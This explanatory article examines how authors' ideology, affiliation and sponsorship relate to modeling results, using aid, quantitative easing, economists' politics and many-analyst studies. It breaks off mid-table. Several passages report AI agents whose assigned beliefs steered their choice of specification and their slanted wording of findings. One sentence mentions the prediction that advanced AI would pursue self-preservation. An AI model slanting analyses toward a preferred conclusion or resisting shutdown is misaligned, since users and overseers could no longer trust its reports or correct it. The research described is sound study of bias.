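# How ideology, affiliation and sponsorship show up in modeling results and forecasts

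## How an author's interests can reach a number

A modeling result is a number that a mathematical or statistical model produces from data and assumptions. Some results are estimates of how the world already works, such as the number of jobs that disappear when the minimum wage rises by 10%. Others are simulated policy costs, such as the revenue a treasury would lose over ten years under a proposed tax cut. Still others are forecasts, such as next year's deficit, oil demand in 2040 or the year in which AI systems will be able to do most office work. Published results of all three kinds often lean in the direction that suits their authors' politics, employers or funders. An author effect is the average difference in results associated with such a trait of the author or funder, whatever the cause.

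These leanings matter because a policy can follow almost mechanically from a number. Economists often combine a theory with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. For the top rate of income tax, the relevant elasticity measures how strongly the income that top earners report responds to the share of it they may keep. If the response is strong, a high rate shrinks the income it taxes, so the best rate is lower. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) inferred economists' politics from the wording of their papers and compared it with their published estimates. They calculated that the optimal top rate is 84% using the estimate with the most left-wing authors and 58% using the one with the most right-wing authors. They do not claim that politics caused the difference.

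Such an estimate seldom depends on the data alone. An analyst also has to decide which records to keep, how to measure each quantity, which other factors to adjust for (the "controls") and which statistical method to use. Together these choices are called the specification. Statisticians call the freedom to make them "researcher degrees of freedom". *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) points out that neither theory nor published guidance reliably identifies a best way to analyze biomedical data.

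A single choice between valid methods can greatly change a result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents (programs built on language models that write and run their own analysis code) the same ten years of trading records for a stock-market fund. One task was to estimate how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Volume can validly be counted in dollars or in shares, and among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point.

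Usually no single choice explains so much. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams of researchers test one hypothesis on one dataset. No two teams made the same major decisions or reached the same set of numbers. The organizers catalogued every decision, but those decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the results. The researchers' beliefs and expertise also explained little, so widely scattered results are not in themselves a sign that anyone's interests influenced them.

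### Three kinds of interest

Political ideology is an author's view of how society ought to run. An economist who favors small government has an ideological stake in the tax elasticity above. Institutional affiliation is an author's tie to an organization they work for or speak for, as when a finance ministry forecasts the growth its own budget will bring. Sponsorship means that someone who gains from a particular answer pays for the study, as when a drug maker funds a trial of its own product.

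Ideology, affiliation and sponsorship are sources of interest, and an interest can act on a person through belief, career incentive or payment. An economist may believe that taxes do harm and stand to gain nothing from saying so. A ministry's forecaster may hold no strong view but know which figure the minister wants to announce. A contract researcher needs the next contract. These influences also mix. A sponsor can seek out and pay a researcher who already agreed with it, in which case the researcher's belief shapes the result more than the payment does.

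An analyst's beliefs can affect a result even when the analyst has no stake in it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes direct incentives, such as career pressure, from the subtler influence of having a hypothesis in mind. An analyst with a hypothesis tends to use it as the reference point, give more weight to evidence that fits it and read ambiguous patterns as confirmation.

It is unclear how strong this pull is, even in experiments that control everything else. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told some AI analysts that a hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible, and the conclusions shifted only modestly. They shifted much more when the analysts were told to look for support. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, by contrast, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief was enough to produce opposing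 conclusions, although the agents were also told to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 specifications before picking one to report, and having so many to choose from may be why the belief was enough.

Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee text from 2009, distinguishes a professional's primary interest, such as valid research or the welfare of patients, from secondary interests, which include money, advancement and recognition. It defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will have undue influence. A person who is influenced may not be aware of it. Because the conflict exists whether or not anyone is influenced, pointing it out is not an accusation.

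Researchers disagree about whether to count belief and ambition as interests alongside money. Lisa Bero, a professor of medicine who studies how sponsors affect research, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that a large body of evidence ties financial interests to biased results, and that she treats an emphasis on non-financial interests as a warning sign of industry involvement. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, reply that prestige and conviction also drive behavior, perhaps more powerfully than money, but grant that researchers have studied them less. This is partly because a conviction, unlike a payment, usually leaves no record that anyone could use to sort studies. The 2009 committee defended the focus on money because money is easier to quantify, and said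 that it is not necessarily more corrupting.

### The path from interest to number

Bero and her colleagues describe four points at which bias can enter health research: the question, the method, the conduct of the study and its publication. They call the sequence a cycle because published research shapes the next questions. A fuller account adds a stage at the start, when people choose to study the subject, and another at the end, when they describe the result.

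Economists' political leanings are related to the fields they choose. Macroeconomists and financial economists lean right on average and labor economists lean left, according to a summary that Jelveh and colleagues wrote of their study for Columbia Business School. So even before any analysis is done, a government that asks labor economists about the minimum wage is consulting a group whose politics differ from those of economists overall.

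Interests can next affect the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if every study were sound, someone who read them all would learn a lot about exercise and little about food. At these early stages, an interest works by selection, which affects who works on what without changing what any one researcher finds. Later, it can also work by influence, changing the finding or how it is reported.

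The analyst then picks inputs and a specification. In a drug trial, the critical input is the control group's treatment. Most of the industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial cannot show that the sponsor's drug works better than a competitor's.

Statistical choices work the same way, though less visibly. Miao and colleagues had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The agents could count either the immigrants living in a country (the stock) or those arriving over a period (the flow). Stocks tended to give negative estimates and flows positive ones, and agents assigned a pro-immigration belief used flows more often. The two camps got nearly identical results at first, but a gap opened as they used earlier results to choose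 new specifications. The choices alone could produce this gap, since it appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to make immigration unrelated to attitudes. Whether human researchers behave this way on the same question is contested. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, report that they do, but Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the association depends on a coding error.

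An analyst also has to decide when to stop checking. Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes a habit among experimenters of comparing a new measurement with the accepted value, looking for a bug if the two disagree, and stopping once they agree. Suppose the true value is 10 and the analyst expects 13. The analysis contains two mistakes, one that adds 3 and one that subtracts 4, so the first result is 9. Because that looks wrong, the analyst searches, finds and corrects the mistake that subtracts 4, gets 13 and stops checking. The analyst has fixed a real bug in good faith, but the result is now further from the truth. Some physicists guard against this with blind analysis, in which an unknown offset hides the result until the checking is over. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) lists related habits, including how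 analysts decide whether to publish now or wait for more data.

Publication bias is the distortion that arises because some results are more likely to be published than others. Bero and her collaborators found an example in internal company documents about gabapentin, a drug that its maker tested against nerve pain. The company had left unpublished a cluster of trials without statistically significant results (results too large to put down easily to chance), while trials with significant results were published. Even if each published trial was accurate, the published record would make the drug look better than it was.

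Finally, an author's interests can affect how results are worded. Two of the agents in the immigration experiment ran nearly the same simple analysis and found nearly the same negative association. The one with the anti-immigration belief described the estimates as "consistently negative", while the other called them "small, mostly negative and non-significant" and attributed them to differences between countries. Sponsors can influence wording too. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which used internal tobacco-company documents to examine a study of secondhand smoke, advises readers to watch industry-funded research for subtle influence on how the results are presented. How much harm this does depends on the reader. Bero notes that systematic reviews, which pool the findings of many studies, use the results, while journalists often report the conclusions.

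Readers will rarely spot any of this from the finished paper alone. Miao and colleagues sent their agents' reports to an independent AI reviewer, which found no major methodological error in 137 of 160. Human experts judged a sample of 40, and a majority of the experts passed 31. The reports that passed came from both camps.

### An author effect is not yet a bias

Bias is systematic error, a consistent deviation from the truth in one direction. An author effect is a gap between groups, which doesn't by itself show which group is off. Suppose industry-funded studies of some quantity average 6 and independent ones average 2. The author effect is 4, whatever the true value is. If the true value is 2, the funded studies are biased, and if it is 6, the independent ones are. If it is 4, both are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If it is 8, both are too low, but the funded studies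 are closer.

Groups can also differ because one knows more. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This result could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry go and read them. The worried group's extra knowledge would be a reason to side with it only in the first case.

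AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated page from a group that studies AI forecasts, examines an old collection of predictions. People working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts argued that optimists are more likely to enter the AGI field, so the dates its members gave were probably too early. It conceded that expertise could also explain the gap. If it does, moving the specialists' dates later to correct for optimism would make them less accurate.

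An author with an interest in a result may still be right. A company may fund trials of a drug because its scientists have good reason to think the drug works, and a ministry may know things about its budget that outsiders do not. Telling bias from knowledge requires a standard independent of both interested and disinterested authors. For forecasts, that standard is what eventually happened. But nobody observes the true value of an elasticity, so evidence that an author effect in such estimates is a bias has to come from somewhere else.

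### Terms for the size of an effect

Many studies of author effects use regression, the standard method for relating one quantity to several others at once, or meta-regression, a regression whose data points are published estimates.

- The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. A gap of half a standard deviation between two groups is half that typical distance.
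- An odds ratio compares two groups' odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not; a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 90% of one group's studies favor a drug and 50% of another's do, the odds are 9 and 1 and the odds ratio is 9, although the first group's studies are only 1.8 times as likely to favor it.
- A fixed effect is a separate term in a regression for each country, journal or other unit. It absorbs whatever is stable about that unit, so that the comparison left over is one within units.
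- A 95% confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data under one chosen analysis. Over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value if that analysis is sound.

A confidence interval therefore leaves out uncertainty about the choice of analysis, which can be the larger part of the total. In the immigration data, the central 95% of results from all analyses that passed review covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

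## How author effects are measured across many studies

To measure an author effect, researchers gather every estimate they can find of the same quantity and check whether the estimates vary with who produced them. A single study cannot show the effect because there is nothing to compare it with. The usual tool is meta-regression, which economists have often used to study research on foreign aid. *Finally a breakthrough?* (Doucouliagos and Paldam, 2014) drew on 1,777 estimates, from 141 papers, of whether aid raises economic growth in the countries that receive it.

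### From published papers to a data set

The first step is to find the papers, including unpublished ones, since journals may have turned some of those down because of their results. The estimates then have to go onto one scale. Doucouliagos and Paldam used the partial correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely aid and growth move together after adjusting for a paper's other variables:

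r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to the next. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observations minus the number of coefficients the paper estimated. A t of 1.04 with 162 degrees of freedom gives a partial correlation, r, of about 0.08. The conversion makes papers with different units comparable, but r does not measure how much growth a given amount of aid produces.

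Someone then has to read every paper and record its traits, such as the country, period, method, authors' employers and, where possible, funders. Some traits take judgment to code. In *Fifty shades of QE*, which compared research by central bankers with research by academics, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) counted an author at the Bank for International Settlements as half a central banker because the bank has close ties to central banks. Other traits, such as an author's national background, are easier to code. Fabo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Asatryan and others in which estimates of the fiscal multiplier (how much output changes when government spending or taxes change) varied with that background.

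Some estimates are much more precise than others, so meta-analysts give more weight to those with small standard errors. If one paper contains forty regressions on nearly the same data, treating them as forty independent findings makes the evidence look stronger than it is. To avoid this, meta-analysts can keep a single preferred estimate from each paper, or keep them all but "cluster" by paper, which means calculating the uncertainty on the assumption that estimates from the same paper may share errors. In the aid data, clustering cut the t values to roughly a third.

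### The equation

The regression is then:

estimate = c + a × SE + g × author + controls + error

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and "author" is 1 if the paper has the author trait being studied and 0 if it does not. The coefficient g is the author effect after accounting for the other terms in the equation. The controls are other traits of the study, such as its period or method. The error term contains chance and factors that nobody coded. The constant, c, is the expected estimate from a hypothetical study with no sampling error whose authors lack the trait.

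The a × SE term tests for publication bias. If researchers published every result, imprecise estimates would vary widely but would be too low as often as too high, so their average would match that of the precise studies. A plot of estimates against precision would look like a symmetrical funnel. If only positive, statistically significant results were published, a study with a standard error of 0.05 would need an estimate of about 0.1 to qualify, while one with a standard error of 0.3 would need about 0.6. The published imprecise studies would therefore have inflated estimates, so a would be greater than zero. The constant is then an average corrected for publication bias.

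This correction can change the conclusions. The raw average of the aid estimates is a partial correlation of 0.066, and the corrected average is 0.031, which Doucouliagos and Paldam consider too small to matter in practice. Between papers from 2007 and 2008 and those from 2009 to 2011, the raw average rose from 0.010 to 0.084, while the corrected average fell from 0.039 to 0.019. Doucouliagos and Paldam attribute the rise to stronger selection of results rather than to more effective aid or better measurement. The correction is itself uncertain, because with clustering, a is only 1.4 standard errors from zero in the full data set.

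It can also miss some kinds of selection. Doucouliagos and Paldam (2011), in *The robust result in meta-analysis of aid effectiveness*, distinguish censoring, where estimates with an unwelcome sign or size go unpublished, from polishing, where researchers favor strong results whatever their sign. Polishing spreads the estimates in both directions, so the average, and therefore a, may hardly change.

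To check whether sponsors publish more selectively than others, an analyst can let "author" stand for sponsorship and add another term, b × SE × author. The slope is then a for independent studies and a + b for sponsored ones. If b is 1 and g is 0, sponsored estimates exceed independent ones by 0.1 when the standard error is 0.1, and by 0.5 when it is 0.5. This pattern would arise if sponsors left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. If b is 0 and g is 0.3, the gap is 0.3 at every level of precision, which suggests a cause that larger samples do not remove, such as testing a drug against a placebo when a rival drug exists.

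A positive b can have causes other than shelved studies. A sponsor's analysts would produce the same pattern if they tried different specifications until an imprecise study gave a favorable result. Small sponsored studies may also differ from large ones, for instance in which patients they enroll.

### Two aid agencies and their theories

Economists at the World Bank argued that foreign aid raises growth in countries with good economic policies. A group in Copenhagen, financed by the Danish aid agency Danida, argued that aid, like medicine, helps in moderate doses and harms in large ones. In *Conditional aid effectiveness*, Doucouliagos and Paldam (2005) gathered 23 papers that tested the World Bank's theory and took each paper's preferred estimate of how much good policy adds to the effect of aid.

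The six papers by the World Bank group averaged 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30. The four by the Danida group averaged 0.03, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.05. Across all 23 papers, the average was not distinguishable from zero. A meta-regression on the two affiliations, the number of countries and whether a journal had published the paper accounted for about 70% of the variation in whether papers found a significant positive effect. Some of that fit is probably due to chance, because the regression used four explanatory variables and only 23 papers.

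The contrast between the groups is large, but it rests on ten papers. The World Bank group was concentrated in one department, whose director, Paul Collier, and division head, David Dollar, were the two most prolific authors in the aid literature. The contrast cannot show whether they defended the theory because the Bank liked it or because they were attached to it and would have defended it anywhere. One member of the group, Jakob Svensson, rejected the theory while at the Bank.

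A companion study of aid's overall effect, Doucouliagos and Paldam's *Aid effectiveness on growth* (2005), covered 543 estimates from 68 papers. After controls, the Danida group's partial correlations were about 0.1 higher than other researchers', a gap about as large as the average estimate. Authors who thanked other aid researchers in their acknowledgments also tended to report higher figures. Doucouliagos and Paldam took this as a sign that researchers confirm their associates' results, but added that their colleagues' advice may simply have improved the papers.

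All of this can happen without dishonesty. Paldam wrote in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat that "a research result happens when a researcher stops searching". Barlow describes a similar habit among physicists.

### Controlling for the channel

An author effect may shrink or vanish once the regression controls for method, but the authors' interests may still have contributed to it.

Take an invented example. Analysts can estimate some quantity by method A, which always yields 1.8, or by method B, which always yields 0.9. Authors affiliated with an interested institution use A three times in four, and independent authors use it once in four. The averages are:

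- affiliated: 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.575
- independent: 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125

The gap is 0.45. Once the regression controls for method, it compares affiliated papers only with independent papers that used the same method. Every paper that used A got 1.8 and every paper that used B got 0.9, so g is now zero.

The meaning of this zero depends on why affiliated authors prefer A. If they learned A as students and would have used it wherever they worked, their affiliation did not affect their results. If they chose A because it gives the answer their institution likes, affiliation affected the results through the choice of method, and controlling for method removes the effect the analyst set out to measure. The regression output is identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence about how the authors chose their method.

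The same caution applies to any study trait that authors can choose. For example, comparing only trials of the same two drugs removes any effect the sponsor had on the choice of drugs. The argument over the immigration experiment is also partly about which controls belong in the comparison. It is sensible to report the gap both with and without the control. Without a control for method, the gap includes everything that goes with affiliation, and adding the control removes the part that comes from differences in method.

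The estimated effect of affiliation can even change sign when controls are added, so a reader who sees only one regression could be too confident in its result. In the Doucouliagos and Paldam study of aid and growth, the World Bank group's partial correlations were 0.15 lower than others' when affiliation was the only explanatory variable. With controls for nearly everything the study coded, they were 0.05 higher, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the same controls but more weight on large samples, they were 0.09 lower. Several of these controls describe how a paper handled economic policy and institutions, the focus of the Bank's own theory, so they may have absorbed part of the effect. The Danida group's partial correlations, conversely, were only 0.01 higher than others' before any controls.

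### The dispute over quantitative easing

Quantitative easing (QE) is a policy in which a central bank buys bonds on a large scale to stimulate the economy. Because central banks also produce much of the research on whether it works, they are in effect grading themselves. Fabo and colleagues collected 54 papers on QE and similar programs in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Their averages were:

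| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Peak effect on the price level | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Peak effect on output, per 1% of GDP in purchases | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Papers with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

In the study's main regression, which controlled for country and for the number and experience of authors, papers written entirely by central bankers reported peak effects 0.72 percentage points larger on output and 1.28 points larger on prices than papers with no central bank authors. The difference for output was significant only at the 10% level. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts.

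Central bankers were also about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a simulation built on economic theory over a purely statistical model of how economic series move together. Fabo and colleagues left this choice out of their main regression because it "could be strategic", which is the problem in the invented example. When they controlled for it, the gap grew in 27 of 36 regressions. So this choice did not produce the gap, although researchers using either kind of model still have many other choices to make.

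The team then looked for signs that employers had influenced the results. They followed 27 central bank researchers who changed jobs or titles within five years of releasing a paper but stayed in central banking. Researchers whose estimate of the output effect was one standard deviation larger rose about 0.6 of a rank further (one rank is the step from economist to senior economist). The link was no longer statistically significant when the team included people with no recorded job change, and the team found no such link for inflation estimates.

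Germany's Bundesbank provided another test because its leaders had publicly opposed QE. Papers with a Bundesbank author reported a peak effect on output 0.88 points below the academics' average. This is consistent with researchers leaning toward their managers' views, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

A survey showed how such influence could work. Fabo and colleagues approached 54 heads of research, and 24 replied. Managers reviewed draft papers at least sometimes in 21 of these banks, and always in nine. In 17 they at least sometimes assigned topics, and in eight the bank's board sometimes had a say in whether a paper could appear. This involvement allows for influence, but many research directors use it to help their staff write better papers. The gap could also arise because economists who believe in QE are more likely to join central banks, but Fabo and colleagues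 had no evidence for or against that. They also found no sign that researchers judged their own bank's program more favorably than another bank's, though few papers allowed the comparison.

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reproduced the original results and then tested how much they depended on a few extreme papers. Ordinary regression picks the line that minimizes the sum of squared distances from it, so a paper four units from the line counts sixteen times as much as a paper one unit away. Median regression minimizes the sum of the distances themselves, so the farther paper counts only four times as much. With median regression, the gaps were about half as large on average, and only two of 24 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. A method that discounts outliers even more heavily made the gaps 75% smaller, and none was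 significant. The finding about positive language held under every method. The career result was also weaker. With Weale and Wieladek's way of calculating uncertainty, it was not significant at the 5% level in any version with full controls.

Weale and Wieladek disclosed that the sample included their paper on QE, written at the Bank of England. It was one of the five papers with the largest peak effects on output. Three of the four authors on the other side of the debate also had central bank posts.

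Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied in *Fifty Shades of QE* that the extreme papers deserved full weight. Most had appeared in respected journals, some had hundreds of citations, and heads of the US Federal Reserve had cited several in speeches. They pointed out that a seismologist would not discount the largest earthquakes. The ten papers with the largest peak effects on output all had at least one central bank author. They also compared the two groups at many points in the distribution of estimates. The gap was positive at 151 of 152 points, but not significant at most. For the peak effect on output, the gap widened from 0.77 percentage points near the bottom of the distribution to 1.87 near the top.

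The count of 151 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neighboring points draw on the same few papers. Influential estimates are also not necessarily accurate, and central bankers may cite a paper because it makes their policy look good. But the reanalysis does not show that the large estimates are wrong. Much of the gap between central bank and academic papers comes from a limited number of central bank papers with very large estimates, which no paper written only by academics matched. Those estimates belong in a comparison of the research that has shaped opinion about QE. The median is a better guide to whether a typical central bank paper differs from a typical academic one, and the difference in medians is smaller and might be zero.

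### What meta-regression cannot see

Meta-analysts also have researcher degrees of freedom. In *Aid and Growth*, Mekasha and Tarp (2011) rechecked the data on aid. According to Doucouliagos and Paldam, Mekasha and Tarp found errors in less than 0.2% of the entries and got almost the same basic result, a corrected average of 0.03. With a different statistical model and different controls, however, they concluded that aid works. Tarp belonged to the Danida-financed group, and the Danish government helped fund the research program behind the paper. Doucouliagos and Paldam were defending a conclusion they had already published.

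Unrecorded interests are a more basic problem. An employer is usually easy to look up, but a grant or consulting fee may not be. Aid agencies sponsor much of the research on aid, but Doucouliagos and Paldam note that data on who sponsored which studies are mostly unavailable, because economics has only begun to adopt the disclosure rules that medical journals enforce. Missing disclosures tend to make author effects look smaller than they are. In the earlier example, funded studies average 6 and independent ones 2. If a quarter of the studies coded as independent had the same funding, the "independent" average would rise to 3 and the measured gap would fall from 4 to 3.

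Even with perfect records, the data would contain no true value to compare the estimates with. Fabo and colleagues say it remains unclear whether central bankers or academics are closer to the truth about QE. Central banks know their own policies well, and academics may be biased because journals prefer strong results. In simulations, where the researcher knows the true value, correcting with the standard-error term usually brings the average closer to it. But the correction only captures distortions that grow as studies get less precise, so it can't settle the question. If every author made the same mistake, in large and small studies alike, the funnel would be symmetrical, g would be zero and the average would still be wrong.

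## Economists' and social scientists' politics and the estimates they report

Economists' politics are harder for a meta-analyst to look up than their employers, because few economists state their politics in print. Surveys are one way to find out. In the 1990s, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed labor economists and public finance economists (who study taxes and government spending) at forty leading American universities. About half replied. The survey covered their policy views, their best estimates of the parameters relevant to those policies, and their values, such as how they weighed equality against efficiency.

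Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba reported in 1998 that economists' policy positions followed their values more closely than their parameter estimates. According to Jelveh and colleagues, the three ranked the "strong correlation between economists' positions and their values" among their most important results and said that understanding it would take more research.

Such a correlation can be harmless. Two economists can agree that a higher minimum wage would raise pay for many workers and put a few out of work, and still disagree about whether it should be raised. But if economists' values also affect their estimates, readers who want only the facts get some of the author's values too. A survey of opinions can't show whether this happens in published research. That requires comparing economists' politics with the estimates in their papers.

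### Reading politics from the wording of articles

Jelveh and colleagues first identified economists whose politics are on public record by matching more than 53,000 names from the American Economic Association's membership lists against federal records of campaign donations above $200 and the signatures on 35 petitions, most of them about economic policy. They labeled an economist −1 for giving more often to Democrats and signing more left-leaning petitions, and +1 for the reverse. Many had only donated or only signed, so their label rested on that one measure. The two measures agreed for all but one of the 238 economists who had done both. Of these, 164 were on the left, 73 were on the right, and one had an ambiguous donation record.

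This produced labels for 2,471 economists with articles in the team's collection. Most economists whose estimates the team wanted to study had never donated or signed anything, so the team trained a program to predict the label from the wording of an economist's articles. Many of the most predictive phrases mainly indicate an economist's field. "Minimum wage" and "child care" predict a left-leaning label and "rent seeking" and "stock return" a right-leaning one, so a program that relied on them would partly be sorting labor economists from financial economists. To reduce this problem, the team let a phrase's political association vary by topic. "Transaction cost", for example, leans right in articles on labor discrimination and left in articles on macroeconomic policy.

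The team tested the program on labeled economists who were not in its training data. Given one economist from the left and one from the right, it ordered them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is too low to infer much about any one person, but the program can still be useful for averages over many people.

The scores also fit evidence from outside the training data. The journals with the most right-leaning language were largely the ones that free-market economists had named as their favorites in an earlier survey. Jelveh and colleagues also scored 39 members of a panel of prominent economists, and those with more right-leaning scores gave free-market answers to policy questions more often. In a 2013 study, Gordon and Dahl had found no divide between liberals and conservatives in the panel's answers.

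### Politics and 237 estimates

To connect the scores to results, Jelveh and colleagues took existing meta-analyses on five subjects: the minimum wage, labor supply, job training, the effect of unions on productivity, and the wage gap between men and women. The 1998 survey had already linked the parameters in these studies to policies, so the team did not need its own rule for which results count as conservative. For example, a large labor supply elasticity counts as conservative because it means that taxes discourage work more.

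The team averaged the estimates within each paper and the political scores of each paper's authors, which left one estimate per paper, 237 in all. The regressions included a fixed effect for each meta-analysis, so they compared minimum-wage papers with other minimum-wage papers rather than with papers on unions.

Papers by more right-leaning authors tended to report more conservative estimates. The expected estimate differed by about one standard deviation between the most left-leaning and most right-leaning authors in the sample. That is a large difference, but most authors are much closer together politically. The regression explains only 4% of the variation in the standardized estimates, so an author's predicted politics is a weak predictor of what any single paper will report.

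The direction of the result is more consistent than its size. Jelveh and colleagues ran 324 versions of the analysis, with different measures of politics, outcomes, weights and controls. The association was positive in 93% of them, but positive and statistically significant in only 29%. They tested whether chance could produce this pattern by shuffling the political scores among the papers a hundred times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffled datasets showed a pattern as strong as the one in the real data.

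Random errors in scoring who is on the left probably make the association look weaker than it is. To try to correct for this, the team split each author's words into two random halves, scored both, and used one score to adjust for errors in the other. This raised the slope in the main measure from 0.21 to 0.57, but with a standard error of 0.24, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a modest correction from a very large one.

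The team also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis where there should be no effect, on 262 estimates of parameters with no obvious tie to a disputed policy. These included the value of a recreational area and the speed at which poor countries catch up with rich ones. The slope was −0.01, compared with 0.21 for the policy-relevant parameters. This counts against the idea that right-leaning economists report larger numbers for everything.

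The placebo is less decisive than the two slopes suggest. Both slopes are uncertain, and if the samples are independent, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. Some of the placebo parameters are also politically relevant, including the effect of a country's institutions on its growth and the elasticity of labor demand, which affects how many jobs a minimum wage destroys.

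### When the politics are observed directly

A harder problem is that the scores come from economists' own writing. Suppose an economist finds, for reasons unrelated to politics, that minimum wages destroy many jobs. The economist may then write about the subject in the same terms as opponents of minimum wages, and the program may score the economist as right-leaning. Scores and estimates would be correlated even if economists' politics had no effect on their research.

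Donations and petitions don't have this weakness, so the version of the analysis that uses them directly is an important check. It is also small, because it covers only 46 estimates by the count in the paper's table and 31 by the count in its text. (Researchers have also found partisan leanings among macroeconomic forecasters and credit analysts, whose party they could often look up.)

The association with observed politics was also positive, but not statistically significant. Estimates from the right were about 21 percentile points higher within their literature than estimates from the left, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −7 to 48. The comparable figure for predicted politics, from one end of the sample to the other, was 26 points. Measured in standard deviations, the association with observed politics was much weaker, at about 0.4 compared with 1.0. Jelveh and colleagues later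 call this result significant, but their own table shows that it is not. The confidence interval includes both zero and an effect as large as the one they found with politics predicted from wording.

### What this could do to a tax rate

The tax example of Jelveh and colleagues uses a formula from the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez:

τ = 1 / (1 + 1.5ε)

Here τ is the optimal top tax rate, ε is the elasticity of top earners' taxable income, and the 1.5 reflects how incomes are spread out at the very top. "Optimal" means that the rate raises the most revenue from top earners, not that raising this revenue is desirable.

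The average elasticity in the survey of research that the team used is 0.31, which gives a rate of 68%. The team then asked what its fitted line implies for authors at either end of the political range among people who estimate this elasticity:

| | Elasticity | Calculation | Top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most left-leaning authors | 0.20 | 1 / (1 + 0.30) | 77% |
| Average | 0.31 | 1 / (1 + 0.465) | 68% |
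| Most right-leaning authors | 0.44 | 1 / (1 + 0.66) | 60% |

The figures 0.20 and 0.44 are points on that line, not findings from two particular papers. The team calculated the line's slope from all five subjects together, so the example assumes that politics moves estimates of the tax elasticity as much as it moves, say, estimates of unions' effect on productivity.

The rates are also sensitive to the slope. The example uses a slope of 0.367, but the paper's main table gives 0.279 for the same measure of politics, which changes the elasticities to 0.23 and 0.41 and the rates to 74% and 62%. The political gap in the optimal tax rate is then 12 points, compared with 17 in the published example and 26 in the study's 2022 version. A 12-point gap would still matter a great deal to a finance ministry, but none of these figures is a measurement of how far politics distorts tax research.

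Jelveh and colleagues write that they lack the data and design to establish a cause. They tentatively suggest that many economists have political preferences that lead them, consciously or not, toward particular findings. But economists of different politics may also have learned different methods, and an economist's results may change their politics. When the team scored authors only on the first half of their papers, the association between politics and findings remained, which makes this last explanation less likely. A clean test is hard to imagine, because anything that changed a person's politics might also change whether they became an economist and which field they entered.

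### The same data for 71 teams

Breznau and colleagues' immigration experiment rules out some of these explanations, because every team had the same question and data. Its organizers recruited social scientists through academic networks and social media, offered them co-authorship, and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The final data cover 158 researchers in 71 teams, who estimated 1,253 regression models.

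The original analysis had found that the researchers' beliefs played little role, but George Borjas, an economist who studies immigration, thought it had missed a political pattern. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, Breznau at first suspected the pattern was a fluke and would disappear under other statistical models. Borjas and Breznau then analyzed it together.

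Before the teams saw any data, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (toughest) to 6 (most relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6. Nobody chose 0, and fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. They called any other team anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2, and moderate if none had. This looser rule yielded only nine anti-immigration teams, but without it there would have been hardly any.

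Every team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect in 17 European countries, then extended the analysis as it saw fit. This shared starting point may be one reason most estimates were close to zero. The estimates measure how the probability of supporting social programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of −0.07, for instance, means that probability falls by seven percentage points. About a tenth of the estimates were below −0.071 and a tenth were above 0.052.

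| | Pro-immigration (31 teams) | Moderate (31 teams) | Anti-immigration (9 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Difference from moderate teams after controls | +0.027 | 0 | −0.057 |
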